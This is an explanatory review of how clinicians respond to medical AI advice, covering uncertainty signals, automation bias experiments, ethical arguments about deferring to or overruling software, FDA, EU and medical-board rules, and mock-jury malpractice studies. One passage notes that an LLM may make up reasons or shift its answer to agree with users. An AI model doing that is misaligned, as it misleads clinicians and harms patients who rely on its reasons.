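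A reliability figure also doesn't tell the doctor what to check. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, try to trace the uncertainty to particular facts about the patient. Their software compresses the patient's data and then tries to rebuild it. Facts that it rebuilds badly are a sign that the patient differs from those it learned from, and the errors count for more if the fact matters to the prediction:

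Uncertainty = sum, over all facts, of (importance to the prediction × error in rebuilding the fact)

In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. The uncertainty was 0.916, and 0.48 of it came from the entry for smoking, which was just "yes." An oncologist pointed out that a doctor would need to know how much the man smoked, which takes a few seconds to ask. In a user study, explanations that broke down the uncertainty this way made medical experts more confident in right predictions and less confident in wrong ones than an uncertainty score alone did.

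### Why silence is also a signal

Another option is selective prediction, in which the software hides advice that is probably wrong. COMPOSER does something similar when it marks a patient's sepsis risk as "indeterminate." *Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues for selective prediction because clinicians must verify every suggestion, and a confident but wrong one can bias them. In its example, the software rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and uses a threshold of 6 to decide which recommendations to show.

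*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) found that physicians and an AI did better together than either did alone when the AI read chest X-rays first and left the uncertain ones to the physicians. But researchers usually test this approach, called selective prediction, by combining answers that doctors and an AI gave separately. This method assumes that a doctor who knows the AI has withheld its advice will decide as if there were no AI.

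*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. Each treated nine written cases of respiratory failure, the first three without AI. For the other six, one group saw the AI's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, including the wrong ones. The other group saw "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong rating. The table covers only the conditions for which the software would withhold a rating.

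| | No AI | Rating shown | Rating withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the ratings prevented the additional unnecessary treatment but not the additional missed treatment. Clinicians' diagnoses followed the same pattern. Overall accuracy was 55%, not significantly different from the 62% without AI, but missed treatment increased significantly. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

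Clinicians apparently took the missing rating as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition." The ratings still on the screen may also have drawn their attention. For example, if a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, a doctor who sees a high rating for heart failure could stop looking before considering pneumonia.

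Ordinary alerts could encourage the same mistake. In the earlier sepsis example, almost 99% of patients without an alert didn't have sepsis, so taking silence as good news was usually right. A doctor might carry that habit over to software whose silence only means that its prediction is uncertain. But if habit were the main cause, the rate of missed treatment should have risen most among clinicians who had used decision support before, and it rose by 2 points among them compared with 13 points among the others. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

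The researchers also gave selective prediction an advantage it wouldn't have in a hospital. They used the patients' known diagnoses to hide every wrong rating, and only about 11% of the ratings they hid were right. Software in a hospital wouldn't have the diagnoses to check against, so it would show some wrong ratings.

### When the signal and the advice are wrong together

Errors that the software does not detect are especially dangerous because they reach the doctor with no warning, or even marked as reliable. The income experiment tested this with eight AI errors in the main task, which the researchers chose so that the reliability signal was appropriately low for four and misleadingly high for the other four.

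When the AI's confidence score was low, participants who saw it had 39% lower odds of following a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer. When the score was high, their odds were 2.8 times as great. For participants who saw the AI's record on similar cases, the odds were 45% lower when that record was poor and 1.9 times as great when it was good. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw the record were still more likely to follow the error than people who saw only the answer, and the record's advantage over the confidence score wasn't statistically significant, although *Beyond Confidence Scores* describes the record as especially valuable in these cases.

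Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a similar problem when 184 members of the public solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI. Seeing the AI's advice raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points when it stated high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, but by only 2 points when this pattern was reversed.

Citations had the same effect on the 46 physicians who answered dermatology questions with CORA. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports that CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. So apparent support was a useful signal on average. Physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to CORA's right one in 77% of cases when they saw support for it, and in 34%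 when they didn't.

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, physicians who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Overall, though, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up only 23 right ones.

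A signal could leave patients worse off. In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Without a signal, a doctor checks them all quickly and catches 40 of the errors. With a signal, the doctor checks flagged recommendations carefully and catches 80% of the errors among them, but relaxes about the rest and catches only 10% of the errors there. The doctor then catches fewer errors overall if the signal flags fewer than 43 of the 100 wrong recommendations.

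| Signal | Errors caught | Errors followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 |
| Flags 70 of the 100 errors | 59 | 41 |
| Flags 20 of the 100 errors | 24 | 76 |

With these numbers, the signal has to flag at least 43 of the 100 errors for the doctor to catch more of them than without it. A signal that flags only 20 saves the doctor time but leads the doctor to follow more wrong advice than having no signal, even if every flag is correct.

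## What ethicists, regulators and medical boards ask of clinicians

A reliability signal can change how much a doctor trusts a recommendation, but the doctor still has to decide what to do when they disagree with it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, chest pain and a fast pulse. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. The patient has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before, so blood thinners are risky. Software that has performed about as well as doctors for over five years recommends a full dose. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and watch the patient closely, and guidelines don't settle which option is better.

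### Asking a second doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement" for diagnosis. The doctor makes a diagnosis first and goes ahead if the software agrees. If the software disagrees, a second doctor has to give an opinion.

Their argument starts from how doctors consult each other. Two doctors' opinions on the same evidence carry equal weight, so a colleague's agreement supports the diagnosis, and the doctor in charge must justify overruling a colleague who disagrees. They can usually settle a disagreement by exchanging reasons. A doctor can't exchange reasons with software that detects patterns, and adjusting its settings until the answer looks sensible only confirms the doctor's original opinion. The doctor therefore has to justify rejecting the software's advice without being able to find out what it is based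 on. Following the advice is no easier to defend, because the doctor can't explain the diagnosis and the software can't take responsibility for it.

Kempt and Nagel compare the software to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with the doctor in charge and then dies before explaining why. In their view, the doctor shouldn't simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. A living colleague can give reasons and share the responsibility.

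LLMs have since weakened part of this argument, because a doctor can ask one for its reasons and dispute them. But an LLM may make up reasons, or change its answer because it tends to agree with users, so arguing with it settles less than arguing with a colleague would.

Some conflicts between a doctor and the software don't require a colleague's opinion. *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022) describes three hypothetical patients being checked for breast cancer. The first patient's doctor has recorded the wrong treatment history. For the second, the software misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in someone who feels well. For the third, the doctor sees no cancer but the software finds an early tumor, and the doctor can understand how the software might be right. Only the third case is a real disagreement. Rechecking the chart and images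 would probably resolve the other two in minutes, so it makes sense to do that before consulting a colleague.

The rule also depends on the doctor making a diagnosis before seeing the software's. In their blog post *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that a doctor could look at the software's answer and work backward to a matching diagnosis. They suggest software that only responds to a diagnosis the doctor has already made. The rule also requires a second doctor, and they accept that where no doctors are available, getting some care matters more. Dr. Parker's patient may not be able to wait for a second doctor. As Pozzi and colleagues point out, that doctor might also recommend a third treatment, such as a clot-dissolving drug.

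### When the doctor and the software agree

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. Two doctors can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. A doctor who treats the software's agreement as confirmation should be able to justify doing so, which is hard if nobody can see how the software reached its answer. By this logic, a second doctor would have to review every case, so AI would slow diagnosis. Jongsma and Sand see this as a possible reason to reject the rule of disagreement.

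A doctor and a program can agree and both be wrong. To illustrate the risk with invented numbers, suppose both judge whether each of 1,000 scans shows a clot. The doctor is right 85% of the time and the program 90%. Their mistakes may be unrelated, or the two may tend to misjudge the same scans, for example because the program learned from doctors' past readings.

| Result | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
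|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 810 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 60 |
| Only the program right | 135 | 90 |
| Only the doctor right | 85 | 40 |

If the doctor and the system make unrelated mistakes, the doctor is wrong in about 2% of the cases where they agree and 61% of those where they disagree. Disagreement is therefore a much better reason to look again, even if Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement proves nothing. If their mistakes are shared, about 7% of the agreed answers are wrong, and the number of disagreements falls from 220 to 130. The rule would then seem less of a burden to the hospital while letting through four times as many errors.

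If a second doctor reviewed every agreed case, and was also right 85% of the time but made unrelated mistakes, they would catch about 13 of the 15 errors but also challenge about 115 correct answers.

### Deferring to the software or overruling it

Another view is that doctors should defer to software that performs well enough. In 2020, Grote and Berens considered a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a possible skin cancer with similar confidence. Grote and Berens write, in a passage that Pozzi and colleagues quote, that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice," since experts' opinions probably went into training and validating the algorithm. But they find it hard to decide how much weight to give the algorithm without knowing how it reached its answer. Bjerring and Busch go further, arguing that a doctor who considers only the evidence should side with a superior system,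 although they worry about how this affects patient-centered care.

In the 1,000-scan example, always deferring to the program gives 900 right answers. The rule of disagreement does better only if the second doctor is right in more than 61% of the disputed cases, or 69% if the first doctor and the program tend to make the same mistakes. That may be difficult even for a doctor who is right 85% of the time overall, because disputed scans are probably harder than average.

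But Dr. Parker's disagreement is about treatment, which accuracy at reading scans doesn't settle. The software compares the patient with similar patients and their outcomes. Dr. Parker can also see that the patient is stable, and hears about the patient's bad experiences with blood thinners and worry about bleeding. Dr. Parker and the software could reach the same findings about the clot and the same estimate of every risk, and still recommend different treatments because they weigh the risks differently.

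The opposite view is that doctors may overrule advice they can't verify. Guidelines from the American Medical Association and the World Health Organization call for clinicians to be able to override AI. Pozzi and colleagues object that such guidelines don't specify when overriding is appropriate. They cite a 2015 roller coaster accident at Alton Towers, a British theme park, in which five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a computerized safety system. A doctor who rejected all unverifiable advice would also have to reject most risk scores, including accurate ones.

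Two versions of the clot case show how these approaches can fail. In the first, the software is right that the patient needs the full dose. In the second, Dr. Parker and the software both recommend the full dose, but the shadow on the scan isn't a clot and the drug can only harm the patient.

| Approach | Software right, doctor wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a second doctor after a disagreement | The patient gets the drug, after a delay, if the second doctor sides with the software | Nobody looks again, and the patient gets a needless drug |
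| Justify agreement as well as disagreement | Dr. Parker has to defend withholding the drug and may reconsider | Dr. Parker has to explain why the shadow is a clot and may notice the mistake |
| Defer to the software | The patient gets the drug | The patient gets a needless drug |
| Overrule unverifiable advice | The patient goes without the drug | There is no conflict to resolve, and the patient gets a needless drug |

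In the second version, only Jongsma and Sand's approach gives Dr. Parker a reason to recheck the scan. It works only if Dr. Parker reconsiders the evidence rather than writing down the first explanation that comes to mind.

Pozzi and colleagues would rather have no standard procedure. They suggest that Dr. Parker could gather more evidence, repeat a test or compromise on a short course of blood thinners. The short course might suit this patient well, but a compromise isn't automatically safer. The pathologists who moved partway toward an AI's poor estimates made their own worse. Leaving everything to judgment also gives the least help to a doctor who has little time to think.

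### What deference does to the doctor

Some philosophers object to deference even when the doctor has looked at the evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak kind, a person follows a system without consulting accessible evidence against it, which can be negligent. In the strong kind, the person considers that evidence but still follows the system, treating its judgment as more authoritative than their own. Philosophers call this epistemic deference.

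In one example, software labels a lung nodule benign. The radiologist notices that the nodule has spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, both well-known warning signs, and concludes that it is probably not benign. The radiologist discharges the patient anyway because the software is supposed to be more accurate.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this radiologist isn't acting autonomously, because the action contradicts the radiologist's own belief. They concede that the argument doesn't cover a doctor who is unsure and reasonably trusts the system more. But if that doctor keeps giving up correct judgments for wrong advice without losing trust in the system, they question whether the doctor can still revise beliefs in light of evidence. They also blame institutions, because doctors may gradually stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide if a hospital demands a long explanation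 each time they depart from the software's advice.

Jovchevski and colleagues base their moral argument on what the doctor owes the patient. A hospital keeps a human in the process so that someone weighs the reasons that apply to that particular patient. The system's general accuracy is a reason to trust it, but doesn't show that it is right in an unusual case. They consider an error a doctor makes by deferring to the system more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system, because a person was there to prevent it.

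One reply is that patients come for the right diagnosis, and a doctor who refuses better advice to protect their own agency fails them. As calculated earlier, a doctor who disagrees with a system that is right 99% of the time will usually be wrong. Kempt and Nagel acknowledge the force of this reply, writing that rejecting more accurate software would mean preferring worse diagnoses because there is no procedure for using it. Jovchevski and colleagues also accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on tasks they can't check.

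The software's track record can also be a reason that applies to the particular patient. If the software did better than radiologists in tests on heavy smokers with spiky nodules, that is evidence about this nodule. If the tests included few such patients, the radiologist has good reason to order another scan. A doctor who trusts a laboratory's potassium result also relies on a track record, and few people would call that a loss of autonomy.

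Harmful deference is also hard to identify while it is happening. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 judgments in the pathology experiment that went from right to wrong as strong automation bias. The experts also corrected 29 wrong judgments by trusting the same AI, and they couldn't have known at the time which changes would help. An objection to deference itself, rather than to its bad results, would apply to all 67 changes.

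### Responsibility without the time or means to check

All of these arguments hold only if the doctor could have done something else. In the earlier example, checking 50 alerts a day would take 100 minutes. If nobody gives the doctor that time, it seems unfair to blame them for not noticing that an alert was false.

Jovchevski and colleagues partly agree. They count an error as automation bias only if the person disregarded evidence that someone with the right expertise could have recognized with reasonable effort. If the workload or the software's design made that evidence impractical to find, the error is not automation bias. A doctor who can't find out how a risk score was calculated or tested is in a similar position, even with plenty of time.

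*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues, however, that a clinician can't transfer accountability to a tool that has no capacity for ethical judgment. Kempt and Nagel similarly insist that the doctor must make a diagnosis, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a mistake. But these arguments only show that some person should be responsible. The doctor may have had much less control over the error than the hospital that set the alert threshold and the staffing level, or the company that didn't disclose how it tested the score.

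Kempt and colleagues usefully separate responsibility from blame, suggesting that doctors may remain as responsible as before while their blameworthiness changes. The doctor with 50 alerts can still owe the patient an honest account of what happened and help in putting it right. Blame requires more, such as ignoring a known fault in the software or skipping a check the doctor had time to do.

### The American test

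US law approaches reflection through the software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts a decision support function from regulation as a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
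- It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so not rely primarily on it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version of this guidance, dated January 29, 2026, is not legally binding. FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language what information the software uses, how it produces recommendations, what data they used to develop it and how well it performed in testing. It also recommends that the software point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data.

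FDA thinks software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. It cites automation bias as a reason, saying the bias increases when people have to act quickly. The pathology experiment partly supports the claim about quick action, since time pressure made the experts' errors larger but not more common.

Urgency can change how the FDA treats otherwise similar software. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But if the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it as a device. An alert for sepsis or stroke is also a device, while a drug interaction warning can be exempt.

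The law firm Covington notes in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that FDA hasn't defined "time-critical." Sepsis alerts show why the term is hard to define. Among cases caught by the second version of Epic's sepsis model, the median alert came at least 1.4 hours before doctors first ordered a relevant test or treatment, which is usually enough time to check the alert. But another patient may already be in shock when the alert fires.

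FDA's guidance has no separate test for AI. In one example, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics to suggest what to do after a mammogram. The decision isn't urgent, and the developer states the software's purpose and summarizes its results. FDA would still regulate the software as a device because the developer doesn't fully disclose which information it uses, how the training and test data differed, or which facts most influenced each recommendation.

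Software's exemption from FDA regulation depends on whether a clinician could review its advice, and nobody has to show that clinicians do. The exemption rests on the assumption that clinicians who have the time and information to reflect will usually do so, but many students in the prescribing experiment followed wrong advice that they could easily have checked, and doctors often dismiss drug interaction warnings unread. FDA doubts that clinicians can review the advice of software used for urgent decisions, so it oversees that software itself. But regulating a sepsis alert doesn't make each alert likely to be right, so the clinician still has to decide how to respond.

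In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper's framework takes into account how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is also considering whether to require some devices to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks. Health care provider groups want FDA to make developers responsible for these devices' safety and performance because, they argue, the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). Their argument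 is persuasive for flaws that show up only across thousands of patients, but a developer can't know what an individual patient has told the doctor.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act deals with the overseer more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation. Pozzi and colleagues discuss this provision as an example of the overruling approach. Overseers must also be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

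These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they would start on August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

Article 14 assumes that clinicians who know about automation bias can counter it. The evidence for this is weak, since planted errors still misled the trained physicians in Qazi's first trial. The power to override is also limited, because doctors will use it only after suspecting that something is wrong. But the article also covers the system's design, so a regulator could reasonably ask a developer to show that doctors catch errors when using the product. That would be a better test than whether they have read a warning about bias.

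### Giving reasons to a medical board

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline individual US doctors, issued guidance on AI in 2024. The guidance holds doctors responsible for how they respond to AI recommendations. A doctor who follows a recommendation should be prepared to explain why, and following it without a rationale may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from a recommendation should document the reason and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly. The Federation can't discipline doctors itself, but its guidance can influence the state boards that do.

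This comes close to what Jongsma and Sand want, since a doctor who agrees with the software needs a reason too. It also avoids judging the doctor only by the outcome. A doctor who gave antibiotics just because a sepsis banner appeared could not justify that decision to the board, even if the patient turned out to have sepsis.

The two duties aren't quite equal, however. A doctor who departs from the advice has to write something down at the time, while one who follows it only has to be able to explain later. On a busy shift, that difference makes following the advice easier. Jovchevski and colleagues describe stronger pressure from NarxCare, US software that rates patients' risk of opioid misuse. Doctors may defer to the software without trusting it, because those who prescribe outside its recommendations risk being flagged as overprescribers, which could damage their reputations or even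 lose them their licenses.

The Federation's approach also assumes that doctors can give the real reasons for their decisions. The written override reasons described earlier were usually too brief for reviewers to tell whether the decision was sound. A doctor who followed an alert without thinking could easily write a better explanation weeks later, with the chart open and the diagnosis known. This is even easier when an LLM provides a fluent rationale with each recommendation, because the doctor can repeat it without having weighed it.

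## How juries judge doctors who follow or reject the advice

A patient who wants compensation for an injury usually has to bring a malpractice claim. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain that in both the United States and Germany, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. AI advice matters mainly for deciding whether there was a breach.

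Courts traditionally compared a doctor's care with what other doctors customarily did, though some now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done. In the US, each side hires its own medical experts and a jury decides which to believe. German courts routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

AI advice can serve as evidence of what a careful doctor would have done. If doctors at a hospital routinely use a dosing tool, the patient's expert can argue that a careful doctor would have followed it. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include AI. The advice can also be evidence that the doctor dismissed a warning. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep a permanent record of the AI's findings on the images, so a lawyer could show the jury what the radiologist disregarded.

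In 2019, the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that the law made it safest for doctors to use AI as a "confirmatory tool" for decisions they would have made anyway, according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. A doctor who followed unusual advice would be taking a legal risk even if the advice was better than standard care.

Courts have decided too few cases to test this prediction. Most malpractice claims settle privately and the rest can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases as if they were jurors.

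### Standard care and the AI's advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the first of these experiments, in which about 2,000 US adults each read one of four versions of a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI tool in routine use at the hospital recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version.

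Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Higher ratings meant lower liability. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany, where they also recruited physicians because German courts rely on medical experts.

| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German physicians | German public |
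|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| High dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 experiment, jurors were easier on doctors who followed the AI and on doctors who gave the standard dose. Following the AI added 1.22 points whether the dose was standard or high, nearly twice the 0.68 points added by giving the standard dose.

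Price and colleagues' prediction was therefore wrong for the high dose. A doctor who rejected that dose and gave standard care got no extra protection, and scored slightly lower than one who followed the advice. In *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* (2021), Stremitzer advises doctors to use their judgment about nonstandard advice but to accept it when in doubt. He adds that a doctor who strongly believes the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because that could prevent harm.

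Tacconelli and colleagues describe their US result as a replication, and the four scenarios ranked in the same order as in the first study. But following the AI added only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier effect. Americans may have become less impressed by AI between 2020 and 2023. The comparison is rough because the first study excluded about a third of its participants and the second almost half, mostly for failing checks or not finishing.

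The 248 German physicians were more lenient than the public and thought it was as reasonable to follow the high-dose advice as the standard-dose advice. They all worked at academic hospitals and may have less experience with malpractice cases than the experts German courts appoint.

Participants in every group also knew that the patient had been harmed. A doctor who had rejected the AI's advice therefore seemed to have rejected correct advice, while one who had followed it had made the same mistake as the software. Participants may have given lower ratings more because the doctor missed a chance to avoid the harm than because the doctor disagreed with a computer. If a doctor rejects bad advice and the patient does well, the patient has no injury to sue over.

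### When the AI flags what the radiologist missed

Radiologists have particular reason to worry about such cases. Diagnostic errors account for 71.3% of malpractice claims in radiology, compared with 27.6% in other specialties, and payments since 2010 have averaged $344,197, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*.

In a study published in NEJM AI in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors judge radiologists. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results. In one case, read by 652 people, the radiologist missed a brain bleed. In the other, read by 682, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many sided with the plaintiff.

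| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and its false omission rate is 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and its false discovery rate is 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality much more harshly if the AI had flagged it. If the AI had also missed it, they were not clearly more lenient than when there was no AI. Agreeing with the software therefore does little to protect a radiologist who turns out to be wrong, unless jurors also learn the software's error rate.

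The false discovery rate (1 minus the PPV) is the share of the AI's flags that are wrong. Telling jurors that half of the flags were wrong removed the penalty in the brain-bleed case. In the lung cancer case, telling them either error rate had a smaller effect, and with only about 136 people in each group, these effects could easily be due to chance.

Bernstein told Brown University that people often think of AI as "magic" and sympathize more with radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. That explains the effect of the false discovery rate well. But a false omission rate of 1% means that 99% of the scans the AI calls clear are clear, so jurors may instead have concluded that a bleed the AI missed must have been very hard to see.

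However, the 1% figure could mislead a jury. If 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, an AI that misses half of them and raises no false alarms has a false omission rate of 10 out of 990, or about 1%. The patient's lawyer could point this out in a real trial, but nobody did in the experiment.

Error rates could help doctors even more in a case about a sepsis alert. The PPVs reported earlier for Epic's model at individual hospitals ranged from 12% to 26%, so at least 74% of flagged stays were false alarms. But a doctor can use this defense only if the hospital or vendor has measured the error rate and will disclose it.

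Mock jurors also answer alone, while real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate. Deliberation could increase the AI's influence. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from each group, a majority would initially side with the patient on about 56% of juries when no AI was involved and 92% when the AI had flagged the bleed. If the initial majority usually wins, the gap of 17 percentage points between individuals would grow to about 36 points between juries. But one juror who knows how often such software is wrong might persuade the others to discount it.

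### The pressure to agree

Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that these attitudes give radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI. Patients then have to go through follow-up tests and the anxiety that comes with them. Bernstein raises the same concern about "defensive medicine" in Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

The experiments measured jurors' decisions, so they don't show how common this is among doctors. Fear of lawsuits does affect doctors' decisions in general. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* reports that 76.6% of emergency physicians surveyed in Türkiye said they had reconsidered at least one medical decision because of a possible lawsuit. Reconsidering can mean ordering a needless scan or thinking more carefully.

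A doctor who follows the AI to avoid losing in court could still make a lawsuit more likely. Tobia and colleagues point out that legal risk depends on the chance of harming the patient as well as on how jurors judge the doctor's decision. Suppose jurors side with the patient 50% of the time after a doctor follows wrong advice and 73% of the time after a doctor rejects right advice, roughly as in the brain-bleed case. If following the AI would harm 10 of 100 patients and rejecting it would harm 5, and every harmed patient sues, the doctor loses 5 cases by following and fewer than 4 by rejecting. At these rates, rejecting the advice is legally safer whenever it reduces the chance of harm by more than about a third.

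Most of the time, the doctor can't be that confident. In the earlier model, acting on an alert is better for patients than ignoring it when

PPV > C ÷ (B + C)

With the earlier values (a benefit B of 10 and a harm C of 2), the threshold is about 17%. Now suppose the doctor also counts a personal cost L for dismissing a true alert, because the patient might sue, but expects no legal trouble from acting on a false one. The threshold becomes

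C ÷ (B + C + L)

If L is also 10, the threshold falls to about 9%. Epic's alerts at Michigan and Tufts had PPVs of 12% to 14.5%, between the two thresholds, so a doctor worried about a lawsuit would act on all of them, despite the net harm to patients calculated earlier.

Checking the patient first reduces this pressure. Under the earlier assumptions about the check's reliability, a flagged patient at Tufts has about a 3.5% chance of sepsis if the check finds none. That is below the 9% threshold, so even the worried doctor would dismiss the alert. The doctor would treat anyway only if L exceeded about 45, more than four times the patient's benefit from treatment. Some doctors could fear a lawsuit that much, especially if they expect a jury to ignore the check.

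A low-risk repeat scan may be worth ordering for a possible brain bleed even when the radiologist is fairly sure there isn't one. But a doctor who orders unneeded surgery or antibiotics only for their own legal protection puts the patient at risk.

### Letting the jury see the check

Bernstein and colleagues' second study, published in Nature Health in 2026, suggests that jurors take a check into account. In the case it used, a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke had a brain scan to rule out bleeding before treatment with a clot-dissolving drug. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The drug made the bleeding worse and left the patient with permanent brain damage.

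*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 282 people to two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. When the radiologist read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read it twice. The two-read figure is close to the 56.3% from the earlier brain-bleed case with no AI.

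The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions and rejected the same correct warning. Jurors were more lenient when the radiologist read the scan twice, even though that meant missing the bleed twice. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a double read looks like deliberate professional judgment, while a single read may look like passive deference to the machine. The explanation for the single read is hard to accept, because the radiologist had overruled the machine. Jurors may simply have thought it careless to look only once after a warning.

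The study can't show whether jurors valued the second look or the independent first opinion, because the double read included both. If only the second look matters, a radiologist could get the same legal protection by rereading only the scans on which they disagree with the AI. That would take much less time than recording an opinion on every scan before seeing the AI's result, but the AI could then anchor the radiologist's first reading. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double read also helps when the AI misses the abnormality.

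Participants knew about the first read because the case description included it. In court, the radiologist would need evidence of that read, such as a preliminary report saved before the AI's result appeared. Timestamps in the record could hurt the defense if they showed that the first read took only three seconds.

Notes written after a patient is harmed are much weaker evidence. In *Beware of Reversal of an Anticoagulated Patient with Factor IX*, the physician and lawyer Moore discusses a case in which one doctor wrote the chart three days late and another wrote it seven days late. Moore warns that juries can be very skeptical of such notes because they may be self-serving. He recommends clearly documenting the reasons for departing from a guideline, which seems equally sensible when departing from AI advice.

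Earlier research that didn't involve AI also suggests that missing notes can hurt a doctor's case. *Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?* describes focus groups that acted as juries in a case about prostate cancer screening. Among participants whose version of the notes recorded no discussion of the pros and cons, 83% thought the doctor had departed from the standard of care. One participant said that anything not documented was not done.

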